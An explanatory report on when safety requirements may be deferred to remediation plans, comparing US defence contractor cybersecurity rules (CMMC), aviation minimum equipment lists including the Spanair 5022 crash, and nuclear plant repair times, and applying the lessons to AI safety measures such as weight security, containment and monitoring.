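# Which AI safety requirements should never be deferred to a remediation plan

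## What it means to defer a safety requirement

Deferring a safety requirement means letting an activity go ahead before the requirement is met, usually in exchange for a written promise to meet it by a certain date. Regulators of computer security, aircraft, nuclear plants and medicines allow this for some requirements and refuse it for others. The companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, now have to decide which requirements can be deferred. Some safety measures have to be in place before anyone trains, uses or releases a model, and others can probably come later.

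US defence contractors can defer some security requirements but not others. A firm that handles sensitive but unclassified government information generally has to meet 110 requirements under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). A bidder that fails 22 minor requirements, none of them on a short list that cannot be deferred, scores 88, exactly the pass mark. It may win the contract if it promises to meet all 22 within 180 days. Another bidder fails only one requirement because none of its users has multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password. It scores 105 but may not win the contract until it fixes the problem. Under the rule, published in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), a firm loses five points, the maximum, for failing a requirement if that could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or theft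 of the protected information. It loses the same number for a complete lack of multi-factor authentication.

### Deferrals, gates and waivers

The first bidder has a deferral, which is permission to operate while a requirement is still unmet. It got the deferral by writing a remediation plan, in which it promised to meet the requirement and set out the steps, an owner and a date. The US government's standard remediation plan is the plan of action and milestones, or POA&M. eCFR's *§ 170.4 Acronyms and definitions* describes it as a document listing tasks, the resources they need, milestones and completion dates. Writing the plan does not raise the firm's score, because each of the 22 requirements counts as unmet until the firm has met it.

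The second bidder ran into a hard gate, a requirement that a firm must meet before the activity may start or continue and cannot defer to a remediation plan. The lowest level of CMMC, for firms with less sensitive information, has 15 basic requirements, all of them hard gates. Gates can also apply partway through an activity. *Subpart 204.75* of the defence procurement rules requires contracting officers to check that a firm's CMMC status is current before they award a contract and again before they extend it.

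In the meantime, the first bidder holds a conditional approval, which lapses unless the firm completes the deferred items by a set date. The closeout is the check that deferred items have been fixed. According to the Department of War's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a firm gets one closeout. If any item is still open at that point, the conditional status ends and the firm must start again with a new assessment. If no closeout has happened by day 180, the status expires automatically.

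The exposure window is the time during which the activity runs without the deferred control. The rule intends this window to last no more than those 180 days, but it can last longer. Some of the gaps probably existed before the assessment, and an expired status does not by itself remove government files from a system that still has the gap.

A compensating measure is a temporary substitute that reduces the risk while a required control is missing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes an example from an earlier version of the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company could put in place immediately, the chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve "interim measures", such as keeping the model on an isolated, single-purpose network. These measures had to give the same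 level of assurance as the full standard while being faster or simpler to set up. Anthropic has since replaced that version (METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.1), but the clause is a useful benchmark because it is so demanding. Most substitutes are weaker than the control they replace, so some of the risk remains.

A waiver is a decision that a requirement need not be met in a given case, whether or not a date is set for meeting it later. CMMC's "enduring exception" is close to a permanent waiver for equipment, such as medical devices or test rigs, where full compliance is not feasible. The firm describes the exception and any mitigations in its security plan, and the assessor marks the requirement as met. A gap the firm will never close can therefore score better than one it has promised to close within six months. CMMC also has formal waivers, but according to Pivot Point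 Security (2026), a consultancy, they lift only the need for an assessment and leave the security requirements in force.

Finally, a cure period is time the law gives a violator to fix a breach before a penalty or order applies. It begins only after a breach, and often only after somebody notices it. If a law gives a company 30 days to cure and the authority finds the problem a year after it arose, the exposure window is about 13 months. Nobody assessed the gap in advance and decided that it was tolerable.

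These arrangements differ most clearly when nobody acts. A conditional approval lapses, and the firm loses its permission. A waiver with no end date continues, and a cure period may never start.

Official labels don't reliably show which arrangement applies. Under CMMC, much the same missing protection could go into either of two documents with nearly identical names. If the deficiency appears after a system first complied, the firm may put it in an "operational plan of action", which has no deadline, and the requirement still counts as met as long as the firm reviews the problem and shows progress. If an assessment finds the gap and scores the requirement as unmet, the gap goes on a POA&M, and the firm has 180 days to close it.

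### Five design choices

It is therefore more informative to describe a deferral by its terms than by its name. Five choices matter:

1. Which items may wait. A rule can list them by name, sort them by how much harm a gap could do, or cap the total. The CMMC rule does all three, which is why 22 gaps can pass where one fails.

2. For how long. The limit is usually a date, though it can also be an event. Magic, a company that builds AI coding models, committed to adopting a full system of dangerous-capability tests once one of its models scored above 50% on a coding benchmark called LiveCodeBench, and before developing its models much further. An event seems a better trigger than a date when nobody can predict how fast a model will improve, provided that somebody is actually measuring.

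3. With what substitute meanwhile. The conditions for a contractor's conditional status include no substitute at all, so the firm may work for the full 180 days with the gap open. Anthropic's old clause sat at the other extreme.

4. Who checks the fix. A contractor that assessed itself also performs its own closeout, while one that used an outside assessor needs an outside assessor again. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside assessments widespread. It now relies on self-assessments and a limited number of government-led ones, so most contractors with a remediation plan will be judging their own repairs.

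5. What happens if the date passes. Under CMMC the status expires and the firm becomes ineligible for new awards that require it. Many plans carry no such consequence, and a plan of that sort is hard to tell apart from a waiver.

How much the deadline matters depends on the substitute control and on who certifies the fix. A long deadline is tolerable if the substitute is nearly as good as the required control, but even a short one provides little assurance if the firm certifies its own fix.

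### The AI safety measures at issue

A rule could hold an AI model back until it meets a safety requirement at any of three broad stages: training, internal use, and release. During training, the developer produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the model. During internal use, the developer's own staff and automated systems run the model, often for research and programming, before any outsider has access. Release opens the model to customers or, if the developer publishes the weights, to anyone who downloads them.

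Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or automate a cyberattack. Testers try to draw out everything the model can do, for instance by using a version that does not refuse harmful requests, but OpenAI's policy still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Developers could require these evaluations before release, before internal use, or at checkpoints during training.

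Security of model weights means the controls that stop outsiders and disloyal insiders from copying the model. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that protections against misuse work only while the developer keeps the weights secure. The natural point to require these controls is during training, because the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist.

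Containment limits what a running AI system can reach, for example by confining it to a test environment with no internet connection. It matters especially for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A gap in containment can lead to harm during the test itself, so the requirement would have to be met before the model's first run with such tools, whether in training or in internal use.

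Monitoring means watching what a model and its users do in order to notice and stop harm. It ranges from automatic filters on requests and answers to people reading logs. A developer could be required to have a working monitoring system before internal use or release, but some of the work will always come afterwards, because monitoring is partly meant to catch misuse that nobody foresaw.

Incident reporting means telling a regulator, other developers or the public about a serious failure. A developer can't report an incident before it happens, so a gate would apply to the reporting process: a named contact, a deadline, and a requirement that staff report problems to management. A developer could set this up before training begins, at fairly low cost.

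A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards each level of risk requires. It can require those safeguards at different stages. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR quotes, a model with "High" capabilities needs safeguards against misuse before release, while a "Critical" one needs them during development, regardless of release plans. A regulator could require a published framework before training starts, but its effect would depend on what the framework commits the developer to do. Of the twelve company policies METR compared in December 2025, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development.

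### Why people disagree about deferral

The question, then, is which of these measures should be hard gates, and on what terms a developer may defer the rest.

The argument for deferral is that useful work can start sooner. Requiring everything in advance delays good projects along with dangerous ones, and it favours large organisations that can pay for compliance before they earn anything. The Department of War cited speed and lower barriers for small businesses as reasons for its July 2026 suspension. Regulatory Oversight (2026), a law-firm blog, reports a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports more than 1,100 responses from contractors, over half of them in favour of the suspension, though contractors would have had to pay for the certification.

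The $593,800 is the price of having an outsider check the controls, and the security requirements stayed in force throughout the suspension. A small firm could reasonably object to that price and still accept that it should have multi-factor authentication before it receives government files. Of the five choices, the complaint is mostly about who checks, so it is weak evidence about which items can be deferred.

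The obvious argument against deferral is that the risk remains until the requirement is met. An intruder can exploit a missing control at any time before the remediation plan is complete, and a later repair cannot undo some harms, such as the theft of a model's weights. Deferral also weakens the incentive to comply, because once a firm has its contract, or a developer has its customers, the deferred item competes with newer and more profitable work. If the deadline then passes, withdrawing permission hurts everyone who has come to depend on the activity. This gives the authority a reason to extend the deadline, perhaps more than once, and the deferral can become a waiver without anyone having decided that it should.

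An organisation may drop a strict gate once it becomes too burdensome to respect. This is a particular concern in AI because developers write many of the gates themselves. When Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its safety policy, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, argued that honesty about constraints was better, on balance, than commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI was also concerned that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right to some extent, and how much weight each deserves depends on how often organisations that defer a requirement later meet it, something older regimes have decades of experience with.

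## Cybersecurity rules for US defence contractors and federal agencies

Before CMMC, a US defence contractor could leave a security requirement unmet for years without missing any deadline. Its contract obliged it to implement all 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, the government's standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information on private systems. If it fell short, it had to write a plan of action explaining how it would meet the rest. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the final version of the CMMC rule, notes that the standard set no explicit time limit for these repairs. The plans behind contractors' self-reported scores did not even need milestones. (Department of War is a secondary title for the same department, and older documents use the older name.)

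The Department mostly accepted what contractors reported without checking it. By October 2024 its assessors had examined 357 organisations, including the largest contractors. The industry has at least 200,000 firms, although many of them never handle the protected information.

Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronicle kept by a compliance software company, describes the case of LOGZONE, a firm in Huntsville, Alabama. In June 2026 LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had billed the Navy on two contracts while lacking required security controls from May 2021 to March 2025, including some whose absence could lead to serious exploitation of the system. Government assessors scored the firm at minus 170 on a scale from minus 203 to 110. LOGZONE was presumably much worse than the typical contractor, since prosecutors pick bad cases, but its contracts continued for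 those almost four years.

### The first CMMC and its ban on plans

In 2019 the Department announced CMMC as a way to move beyond "self-attestation". According to Exostar, a company that sells compliance services to contractors, the first version did not let firms use a POA&M in the certification process, so they had to meet every requirement before they could be certified.

That version took effect on 30 November 2020 with a five-year phase-in. It drew about 750 public comments, and the Department began an internal review in March 2021. In November 2021 it announced a revised programme, intended partly to ensure accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance". GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Department also intended to suspend the existing pilot and start writing rules again. The revised programme allowed time-limited POA&Ms.

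The first CMMC's ban on plans protected very little information, because the Department abandoned the programme one year into a five-year phase-in. The ban was only one feature of the programme and may not have been the reason it failed. The replacement rule took effect in December 2024 and began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Most contractors continued under the old open-ended plans for about six years after the Department decided that self-attestation was inadequate.

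### What a contractor may defer

The section of the rule that governs deferral is 32 CFR 170.21, which CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* reprints in full. It permits no POA&M at Level 1. At Level 2 a firm must pass three tests to get a conditional status:

1. Its score, divided by the number of requirements, must be at least 0.8. With 110 requirements the pass mark is 88.
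2. Every item on the plan must be worth one point. The only exception is encryption that the firm already uses but that lacks validation under FIPS, the federal standard for cryptographic products. That gap costs three points, and the firm may still defer it.
3. The plan must not include any of six named requirements.

A firm starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails. A few variations on the earlier example of a bidder that scored 88 show which test determines the outcome.

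| Unmet requirements | Score | Conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point items, none on the excluded list | 88 | Yes |
| 23 such items | 87 | No, below the pass mark |
| Unvalidated encryption and 19 such items | 88 | Yes |
| No encryption at all | 105 | No, a five-point gap |
| No escort for visitors | 109 | No, on the excluded list |

The 80 per cent pass mark does little beyond capping the number of deferred items at 22, because any serious gap fails the second test whatever the total score. A firm with conditional status can have lost at most 22 points, or about 7 per cent of the total, which is much less than the fifth the pass mark might suggest. The total is 313 points, since a firm that met none of the requirements would score minus 203.

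The encryption exception is sensible because the firm already has some protection. Unvalidated encryption may have flaws that government testing would have caught, but it still stops a thief from simply reading a stolen file. A firm with no encryption lacks comparable protection until it fixes the problem.

Points are a less reliable guide when small gaps interact. A limit on failed login attempts and a rule on password complexity are each worth one point. A firm could defer both, which would make passwords much easier to guess than deferring either alone. Multi-factor authentication can't be deferred, so a guessed password should not be enough to get in. But the scoring system has no general way to catch such combinations, and a plan with 22 items has 231 possible pairs.

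### The requirements that can never wait

These are the six Level 2 requirements that the rule excludes by name:

- External connections: controlling the firm's links to outside systems and its use of them.
- Public information: keeping protected material off publicly accessible systems.
- The system security plan: a document that describes the system's boundaries and how the firm meets each requirement.
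- Visitors: escorting them and watching what they do.
- Physical access logs: recording who enters.
- Physical access devices: managing keys, locks and badges.

A contractor can defer a limit on password guessing but not a visitors' log, probably because five of the six listed requirements, all except the security plan, are also among the 15 basic requirements of Level 1. Each of the five is worth only one point at Level 2, so without the list, a firm that holds more sensitive information could defer things that a Level 1 firm has to do immediately. The other basic requirements are worth more than one point, so the second test already keeps them off the plan.

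The system security plan is on the list because nobody can reliably score the other 109 requirements without it. An assessor uses it to learn which computers are in scope and how the firm says it protects them. Without the security plan, the firm also can't know what belongs in its remediation plan.

These gates also take little money or effort to pass. A firm can start escorting visitors immediately, and even a small one can record who holds the keys. That is a decent argument for refusing to defer such items, even where a gap would do only modest harm. Some of the five-point items take substantial money and time, so the case for gating those has to rest on the damage an intruder could do. Even one compromised account can expose sensitive files. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile systems, disclosed that a phishing attack on a single employee's mailbox had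 given the attacker access to engineering documents and possibly export-controlled data. The company found no evidence that the attacker had taken anything.

Level 3, for the most sensitive programmes, adds 24 requirements, according to the eCFR. The threshold is again 0.8, so a firm can defer at most four of them. Seven cannot be deferred: a security operations centre, a cyber incident response team, a risk assessment based on current threats, a plan for supply chain risks, a process for responding to those risks, a written rationale for the firm's security choices, and protection for specialised equipment.

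The first two of these help a firm notice an intruder and react. That makes the permitted deferrals safer, because the firm has some chance of catching an attack through a gap it has not yet closed, whereas without monitoring it might never learn of the attack.

### What happens in 180 days

The remediation period starts on the date of the conditional status. The closeout assessment covers only the items that failed the first assessment, so it would not normally reveal a control that had stopped working since then.

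A firm that succeeds receives a final status. The Department of War's *About CMMC* says this status lasts three years from the date of the conditional status, so the firm gains no extra time by deferring. Section 170.21 contains no procedure for extending the 180 days.

Expiry has less effect on work already under way. Under the notice that put CMMC into defence contracts, the Department can award a contract to a firm with a conditional status (Federal Register, 2025). If that status later expires, "standard contractual remedies" apply to any current contract under the 2024 rule. The Department might withhold money or terminate the contract, but it has to decide to do so. Only the loss of eligibility for the next award or extension is automatic, so a contractor whose next renewal is several years away has a weaker incentive to finish remediation on time than one that is bidding next month.

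A firm that chose outside certification also has to book an outside assessor for the closeout, and the 180 days keep running while it waits, so it could miss the deadline if no assessor is available. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, counts only 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors in late 2025. GAO had warned that the Department had not shown that this workforce could meet demand.

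Early demand was manageable. Assessors had issued 1,074 Level 2 certifications by March 2026, which was ahead of the Department's 2024 forecast of 808 assessments over the first two years (135 in the first and 673 in the second). Meeting demand would have been harder later, with 2,252 assessments expected in the third year and 4,452 in the fourth.

Numbers alone do not show whether the assessors were competent. The DoD Inspector General (2025) called for a quality assurance process to ensure that assessment organisations met all the requirements for authorisation before they received it. Under this proposal, they would not be able to defer any of those requirements until after authorisation. When the report came out, the Department had closed one of the report's ten recommendations, and five were unresolved because officials had not agreed with the inspector general on what to do.

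The certification total is not enough to judge the 180-day limit, because it does not show how many of the 1,074 firms began with a conditional status or how many other firms had a conditional status that expired. Even those figures would cover an unusual group, since many of these firms sought certification before any contract required it and were probably better prepared than the rest of the industry.

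### The objections and the 2026 suspension

Contractors complain that the CMMC rule lets them defer too little and that 180 days is too short for some repairs. The second complaint has had some effect. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the Department's reform task force has outlined short- and medium-term changes. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of that reporting by the security company Hive Systems, says one option is to change the timelines for fixing certain gaps. The Department had not approved any of the options by the end of October 2026.

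A longer window can be reasonable when a repair depends on someone else. A firm may have to wait for a supplier to update specialised equipment, and it can't speed that up by working harder. A fixed deadline treats that firm the same as one that did not start until month five.

The 2024 rule's answer, that the 110 requirements were not new, is fairly strong. The Department already required contractors that handled protected information to meet all of them, and had required a system security plan since November 2016. A firm that fails an assessment in 2026 and then gets 180 days to fix the problems has already had close to a decade to comply. This answer is weaker for a company that has never held a defence contract, and the Department says it wants to attract new entrants.

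Contractors' complaints are often about cost and unclear rules rather than deferral. In the summer of 2026 the Department asked industry which parts of CMMC cost too much. Its internal summaries covered 997 responses, and Hive Systems says respondents often mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation, and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. The Small Business Administration's advocacy office described that uncertainty as the "most frequently cited concern" among small firms. A longer deadline would not help a company that doesn't know which files the rules cover. The Professional Services Council, a trade association, asked the Department to "improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements".

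The Department nevertheless gave cost as the main reason for suspending the next phase of CMMC in July 2026. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the Department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blaming "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. But the Small Business Administration put outside certification at about $593,800 and self-assessment at about $388,600, so using an outside assessor adds roughly $205,000, or about a third of the total.

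Under the suspension, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* tells officials to delete outside assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option or routine modification. The same document forbids waivers during the review, but the suspension had left nothing to waive. In March 2026, four months before the Department dropped the outside check for everyone, GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the purpose of CMMC, which is to verify that companies have the required security.

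The list of exclusions and the 180-day limit remain, but the firm now decides for itself whether it has met them. MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, had told the Department that independent, in-person audits were "a fundamental necessity". Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reports that contractors' self-assessed scores have reached an all-time high while the contractors themselves question whether those scores are right. If a firm can't score itself reliably in the first assessment, there is little reason to trust it to assess its own closeout, when it has a contract to lose.

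A senior official at each firm must still affirm every year that the firm complies, and a false statement can lead to a case like LOGZONE's. Large contractors can also set their own certification requirements for suppliers. In April 2026, L3Harris Missile Solutions told its suppliers to show proof of certification by 30 July or lose their place on programmes that required it. The July suspension does not oblige private customers to drop such demands. Lockheed Martin took a softer approach, letting suppliers with a Level 2 status skip a risk questionnaire even if that status is self-assessed.

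### Federal agencies' open-ended plans

Federal agencies also use POA&Ms for their own computer systems. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires each agency to have a process for planning and documenting repairs to known weaknesses. A senior official authorises each system to operate after considering its risks, including the unfinished items on its POA&M.

An agency's plan looks much like a contractor's, but the terms are looser. FISMA has no equivalent of the one-point limit, so an agency can put a serious weakness on its plan and keep the system running. The agency generally sets its own completion dates, and if it misses one, the system keeps its authorisation unless an official withdraws it. An inspector general evaluates the agency's security programme every year, usually by sampling systems, but this outside check comes after the fact and doesn't cover every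 repair.

Comparing the two regimes is an unreliable test of whether expiry dates work. Even if agencies had long lists of overdue repairs and certified contractors had none, there would be at least three problems with crediting the expiry date for the difference.

First, agencies and contractors are counted differently. An agency's overdue items stay on a list where an auditor can find them, but a contractor that misses its deadline loses its conditional status and is no longer counted. Every contractor with a final status has, by definition, closed all its deferred items. A fair comparison would count how many of the contractors that received a conditional status did so.

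The plans also differ in content. A contractor may defer only minor items, while an agency's plan can include replacing a decades-old system, which needs several years of funding. So contractors would probably close a larger share of their items on time than agencies, even if lateness had no consequences.

Finally, the threat behind the deadline is more believable for a contractor than for an agency. The Department can often hire another firm, but an agency that switched off its tax or benefits system over a late repair would immediately harm the people who depend on it. Some contractors are also hard to replace, and their expiry dates may be as negotiable as an agency's.

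Comparing contractors before and after CMMC avoids some of these problems, because the firms and the 110 requirements are largely the same. But the Department introduced the deadline, the limits on what can go on a plan, and outside closeouts for some firms at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The suspension has partly separated them by keeping the deadline while removing most of the outside checks. The Department still carries out some assessments of its own, and its assessors could recheck a random sample of self-certified repairs to estimate how many of those gaps are closed.

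## Broken safety equipment on aircraft and in nuclear plants

An airline that defers a repair usually has days to fix the fault, compared with six months for a defence contractor, and it often has to restrict how the aircraft flies in the meantime. By default, an aircraft may fly only if it matches its approved design and its equipment works, so under US rules one broken instrument can be enough to ground it. The exception is the minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be broken at take-off and the conditions for flying without them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) calls this permission a deferral, in almost exactly the sense used here.

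Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the minimum equipment list has to work. CMMC Level 2 does roughly the reverse by letting a contractor defer any one-point requirement that the rule does not exclude. When the people who write the rules overlook something, the aviation rule therefore grounds the aircraft if that part is broken, whereas CMMC lets the contractor put the one-point requirement on a remediation plan.

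The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and a board of FAA specialists develops the final version. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never looser. An airline that wants to add an item has to tell the FAA what happens if the aircraft leaves with it broken, how much work this adds for the crew, and what the next most critical failure would be. The last of these is probably the most useful, because an aircraft with one broken item is often safe until something else breaks.

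### What may be broken at take-off

The US rule is 14 CFR 91.213, which eCFR's *Inoperative instruments and equipment* gives in full. It keeps three kinds of equipment off the list:

- Equipment that the aircraft's design standards require and that is essential for safe operation "under all operating conditions".
- Equipment that an airworthiness directive (an FAA order to correct a known danger) requires to be working, unless the directive provides otherwise.
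- Equipment that the general flight rules require for a specific kind of operation.

An aircraft needs its wings and engines on every flight, so these aren't on the list. It needs de-icing equipment only where ice can form and a landing light only at night, so an airline can defer repairing either one if it avoids those conditions. A defence contractor with a missing control rarely has this option, because it can't limit its operations to times when no one is trying to break in.

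The list also gives each item a repair category. The count starts on the day after the crew or a mechanic records the fault.

| Category | Time to repair | Extension the airline can grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

An airline can extend a 10-day repair deadline to 20 days without outside approval. It should tell the FAA within 24 hours of doing so, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege from an airline that abuses it. After 20 days, the aircraft may not fly unless the FAA agrees to a further extension. Grounding is a much stronger consequence than a defence contractor faces for missing its deadline.

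Many deferrals come with compensating measures. Some are maintenance steps that a mechanic must complete before departure, such as locking a faulty valve shut. Others restrict the flight, for example by limiting its altitude, its weight, or the weather it may enter. In one FAA example, the instrument that measures distance to a ground station may be broken if the aircraft stays below 24,000 feet. Such a restriction can remove the need for the broken item. If the measure is an extra task for the crew, some risk remains because a busy crew may forget it.

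The rules are looser for many small private aircraft. Where no list applies, a pilot or mechanic can judge that the broken item is not a hazard, then disable and label it. FAA lawyers have confirmed that even then the owner can't leave it broken forever.

The deferral system is weakest when an aircraft has several faults at once. The FAA tells airlines to track how many deferred items each aircraft has, and warns that a broken component in one system can affect another. But its guidance sets no general maximum and mostly relies on airline staff to notice how faults interact.

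### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed on take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Mechanics had deferred a repair to the aircraft about half an hour earlier. Spain's accident investigation commission (CIAIAC) approved its final report, *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, in July 2011.

The crew had already turned back from the runway once, because a probe that measures the outside air temperature was reading as high as 104 °C. A small electric heater keeps this probe free of ice in flight and should switch off on the ground, but it had stayed on. The minimum equipment list allowed the aircraft to leave with the heater out of action as long as no icing was forecast, so deferring the repair looked harmless on a hot August afternoon. The mechanics cut the heater's power by pulling a circuit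 breaker and logged the fault as category C, which gave Spanair 10 days to fix it.

The pilots then failed to extend the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. The captain interrupted the checklist at that item by asking the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they missed the mistake in their later checks. An alarm should have sounded when they applied take-off power, but it did not, and the aircraft stalled seconds after it left the ground.

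The heater fault could have been a sign that the alarm wasn't working. Both systems depend on the same relay, R2-5, to signal whether the aircraft is on the ground or in the air. If the relay wrongly signals "air", the heater comes on and the alarm switches off. Airlines had reported to Boeing 103 cases of probes overheating on the ground, and replacing this relay solved the problem in 71 of them.

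But CIAIAC could not confirm that this happened. Its tests showed that the relay's heater contacts had at times fused together, which would explain the overheating without affecting the alarm. Some other faults in the relay would have disabled both systems, and the alarm could also have failed for an unrelated reason. The crash and fire had destroyed much of the wiring that might have shown the cause.

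CIAIAC attributed the crash to the crew, who did not set the flaps and slats and then did not recognise or correct the stall. It named the silent alarm and poor coordination between the pilots as contributing factors, but did not list the deferral as a cause. It also found that pulling the circuit breaker had no effect on the alarm, and that the alarm might have failed even if the heater had been properly repaired.

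The deferral may have done some harm by distracting the pilots. The circuit breaker also supplied a system that sets engine thrust, and nobody explained this to the crew. The first officer kept returning to whether the automatic throttle would work, and CIAIAC found that this distracted him from his other duties. CIAIAC also thought that the delay and the heat in the cabin could have made the captain feel rushed. A full repair might have lengthened the delay, though Spanair had a spare aircraft ready, which the captain decided not to use.

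CIAIAC was more critical of how the mechanics had used the list. They did not consult the aircraft's maintenance manual, and they turned to the list without finding the cause of the fault, although Spanair's procedures required them to look for it first. The probe had overheated five times in the preceding days. Crews noticed and logged two of these incidents, but the mechanics who handled them did not look up the May 2008 repair, in which Spanair had fixed the same fault by replacing the relay.

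It isn't clear that the list covered this fault. The relevant entry was for an "inoperative" heater, and this one was producing heat on the ground, when it should have been off. The FAA and Boeing held that a heater producing heat was not inoperative. CIAIAC disagreed, because switching off on the ground was also part of the heater's function. When experts can't agree on what "inoperative" means, a mechanic with a full aircraft waiting is likely to choose the interpretation that lets it leave.

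Requiring a full diagnosis before every deferral would delay flights, and the list exists so that aircraft can depart when there is no time for a long investigation. The European regulator saw no clear benefit in finding the source of a fault first, but Spain's regulator thought airlines should do so. A less demanding rule is to test any critical equipment that shares a part with the broken item. CIAIAC recommended this for the probe heater, so that a mechanic would have to check the alarm before deferring the repair. The list already required the same check when a parking brake indicator was broken.

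Spanair could not defer repairs to the alarm itself, because the list did not allow the aircraft to leave with it out of action. But the alarm gave no sign when it failed, and Spanair required a test only before the first flight of the day, so Flight 5022 may well have left the gate in breach of that rule without anyone knowing. Since 1987, when a similar aircraft crashed in Detroit after a similar mistake, the manufacturer had recommended testing the alarm before every flight. European regulators made that test compulsory two months after the Madrid crash.

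Airlines routinely fly with permitted deferrals, and almost all of those flights land safely, so one crash is weak evidence of how often deferrals cause harm. It is better evidence that a deferral deserves suspicion when nobody knows what caused the fault. The mechanics knew what the heater was doing but not why, so they could not know what else was wrong.

### Safety limits and repair times in nuclear plants

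Each US nuclear plant's licence includes its own version of the list, called the technical specifications. The governing rule, 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR, *Technical specifications*), separates safety limits, which a plant must never exceed, from limiting conditions for operation, which a plant may temporarily fail to meet.

A safety limit applies to a quantity, such as pressure, that could damage the physical barriers holding in the radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator has to shut it down and can't restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator, gives permission. The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an NRC example, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the limit is exactly 1,325.

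A limiting condition for operation is the lowest level of working equipment that the plant needs to run safely. When a plant falls below that level, its operator must either shut down the reactor or take a remedial action that the specifications permit, which for much of the equipment means repairing it within a set time. If the repair isn't finished by then, the default is to shut down. The operator doesn't have to write a remediation plan or ask for approval, because the NRC has agreed to these terms in advance.

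The two kinds of requirement differ in how soon a breach could cause harm. Excess pressure threatens a barrier immediately. A broken standby pump can cause harm only if the plant needs it before it is repaired, and there is usually a second pump.

The first pump's repair can wait because the second pump still works. Reactor designers follow the single failure criterion, which requires the safety systems to do their job even if any one component fails. The NRC explained in a 1980 letter to plant operators that the limiting conditions generally require every redundant component to be in working order so that the plant keeps meeting this criterion. With one pump broken, the plant can still handle an accident, but not an accident combined with another failure. The time allowed for repair limits how long the plant runs in that state.

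Emergency diesel generators, the standard example, power a nuclear plant's cooling systems if it loses its connection to the electricity grid. A typical reactor has two, either of which is enough. The operator usually has 72 hours to make repairs if one is out of service and two hours if both are. An operator that misses the deadline must shut down the reactor within six hours and cool it down within 36.

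While the operator repairs a single generator, it must also check the plant's connections to the grid within the first hour and every eight hours after that. Within 24 hours, it must test the working generator or show that it does not share the fault that disabled the first. Spanair's list did not include this kind of check for the probe heater.

A plant with no working generators gets two hours before it must shut down because an immediate shutdown could be more dangerous than a short wait. Shutting down a large reactor removes a major source of power from the grid, and the disturbance could cause the grid to fail when it is the plant's only remaining supply. A hard gate is less clearly the safe choice when stopping carries its own risk.

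### Setting a repair time by risk

Engineers originally chose the 72 hours largely by judgement. A plant that wants a different repair time can calculate how much risk it adds. The usual measure is the probability of core damage, meaning that the reactor's fuel overheats badly enough to be damaged:

Added probability = (yearly rate with the item out of service − normal yearly rate) × (days out of service ÷ 365)

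Suppose a plant's rate of core damage is normally 20 in a million per year and rises to 80 in a million per year when one diesel generator is out of service. These figures are illustrative but realistic in scale. A 72-hour repair lasts 0.0082 of a year, so the extra 60 in a million per year adds about 0.49 in a million to the probability of core damage.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177 treats an added probability below one in a million as small enough for a single outage. The table compares several repair times with that threshold.

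| Days out of service | Added probability of core damage | Below one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 in a million | Yes |
| 6 | 0.99 in a million | Yes, barely |
| 14 | 2.3 in a million | No |
| 30 | 4.9 in a million | No |

This plant could justify about six days. To justify 14, it would have to cut the increase in risk from 60 to about 26 in a million per year, perhaps by keeping a spare generator connected and ready. The NRC has approved 14-day repair times for plants with an extra power source. The calculation thus allows a longer deadline when the compensating measure is better, whereas CMMC's deadline is fixed at 180 days.

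The threshold applies to each outage separately, so a plant could use its full six days repeatedly without exceeding it. The NRC therefore also considers how much a longer repair time raises the plant's average risk over a year.

Some plants may go further and calculate a new repair time for each outage, based on everything that is out of service. The programme allows a larger risk, ten in a million, but imposes a 30-day backstop. In the example, the larger risk would permit about 61 days, so the backstop would cut the repair time by about half. For a less important item that adds only one in a million per year, the formula alone would permit ten years, which would in effect be a waiver. The backstop also protects against errors in the risk model, since it doesn't depend on the model.

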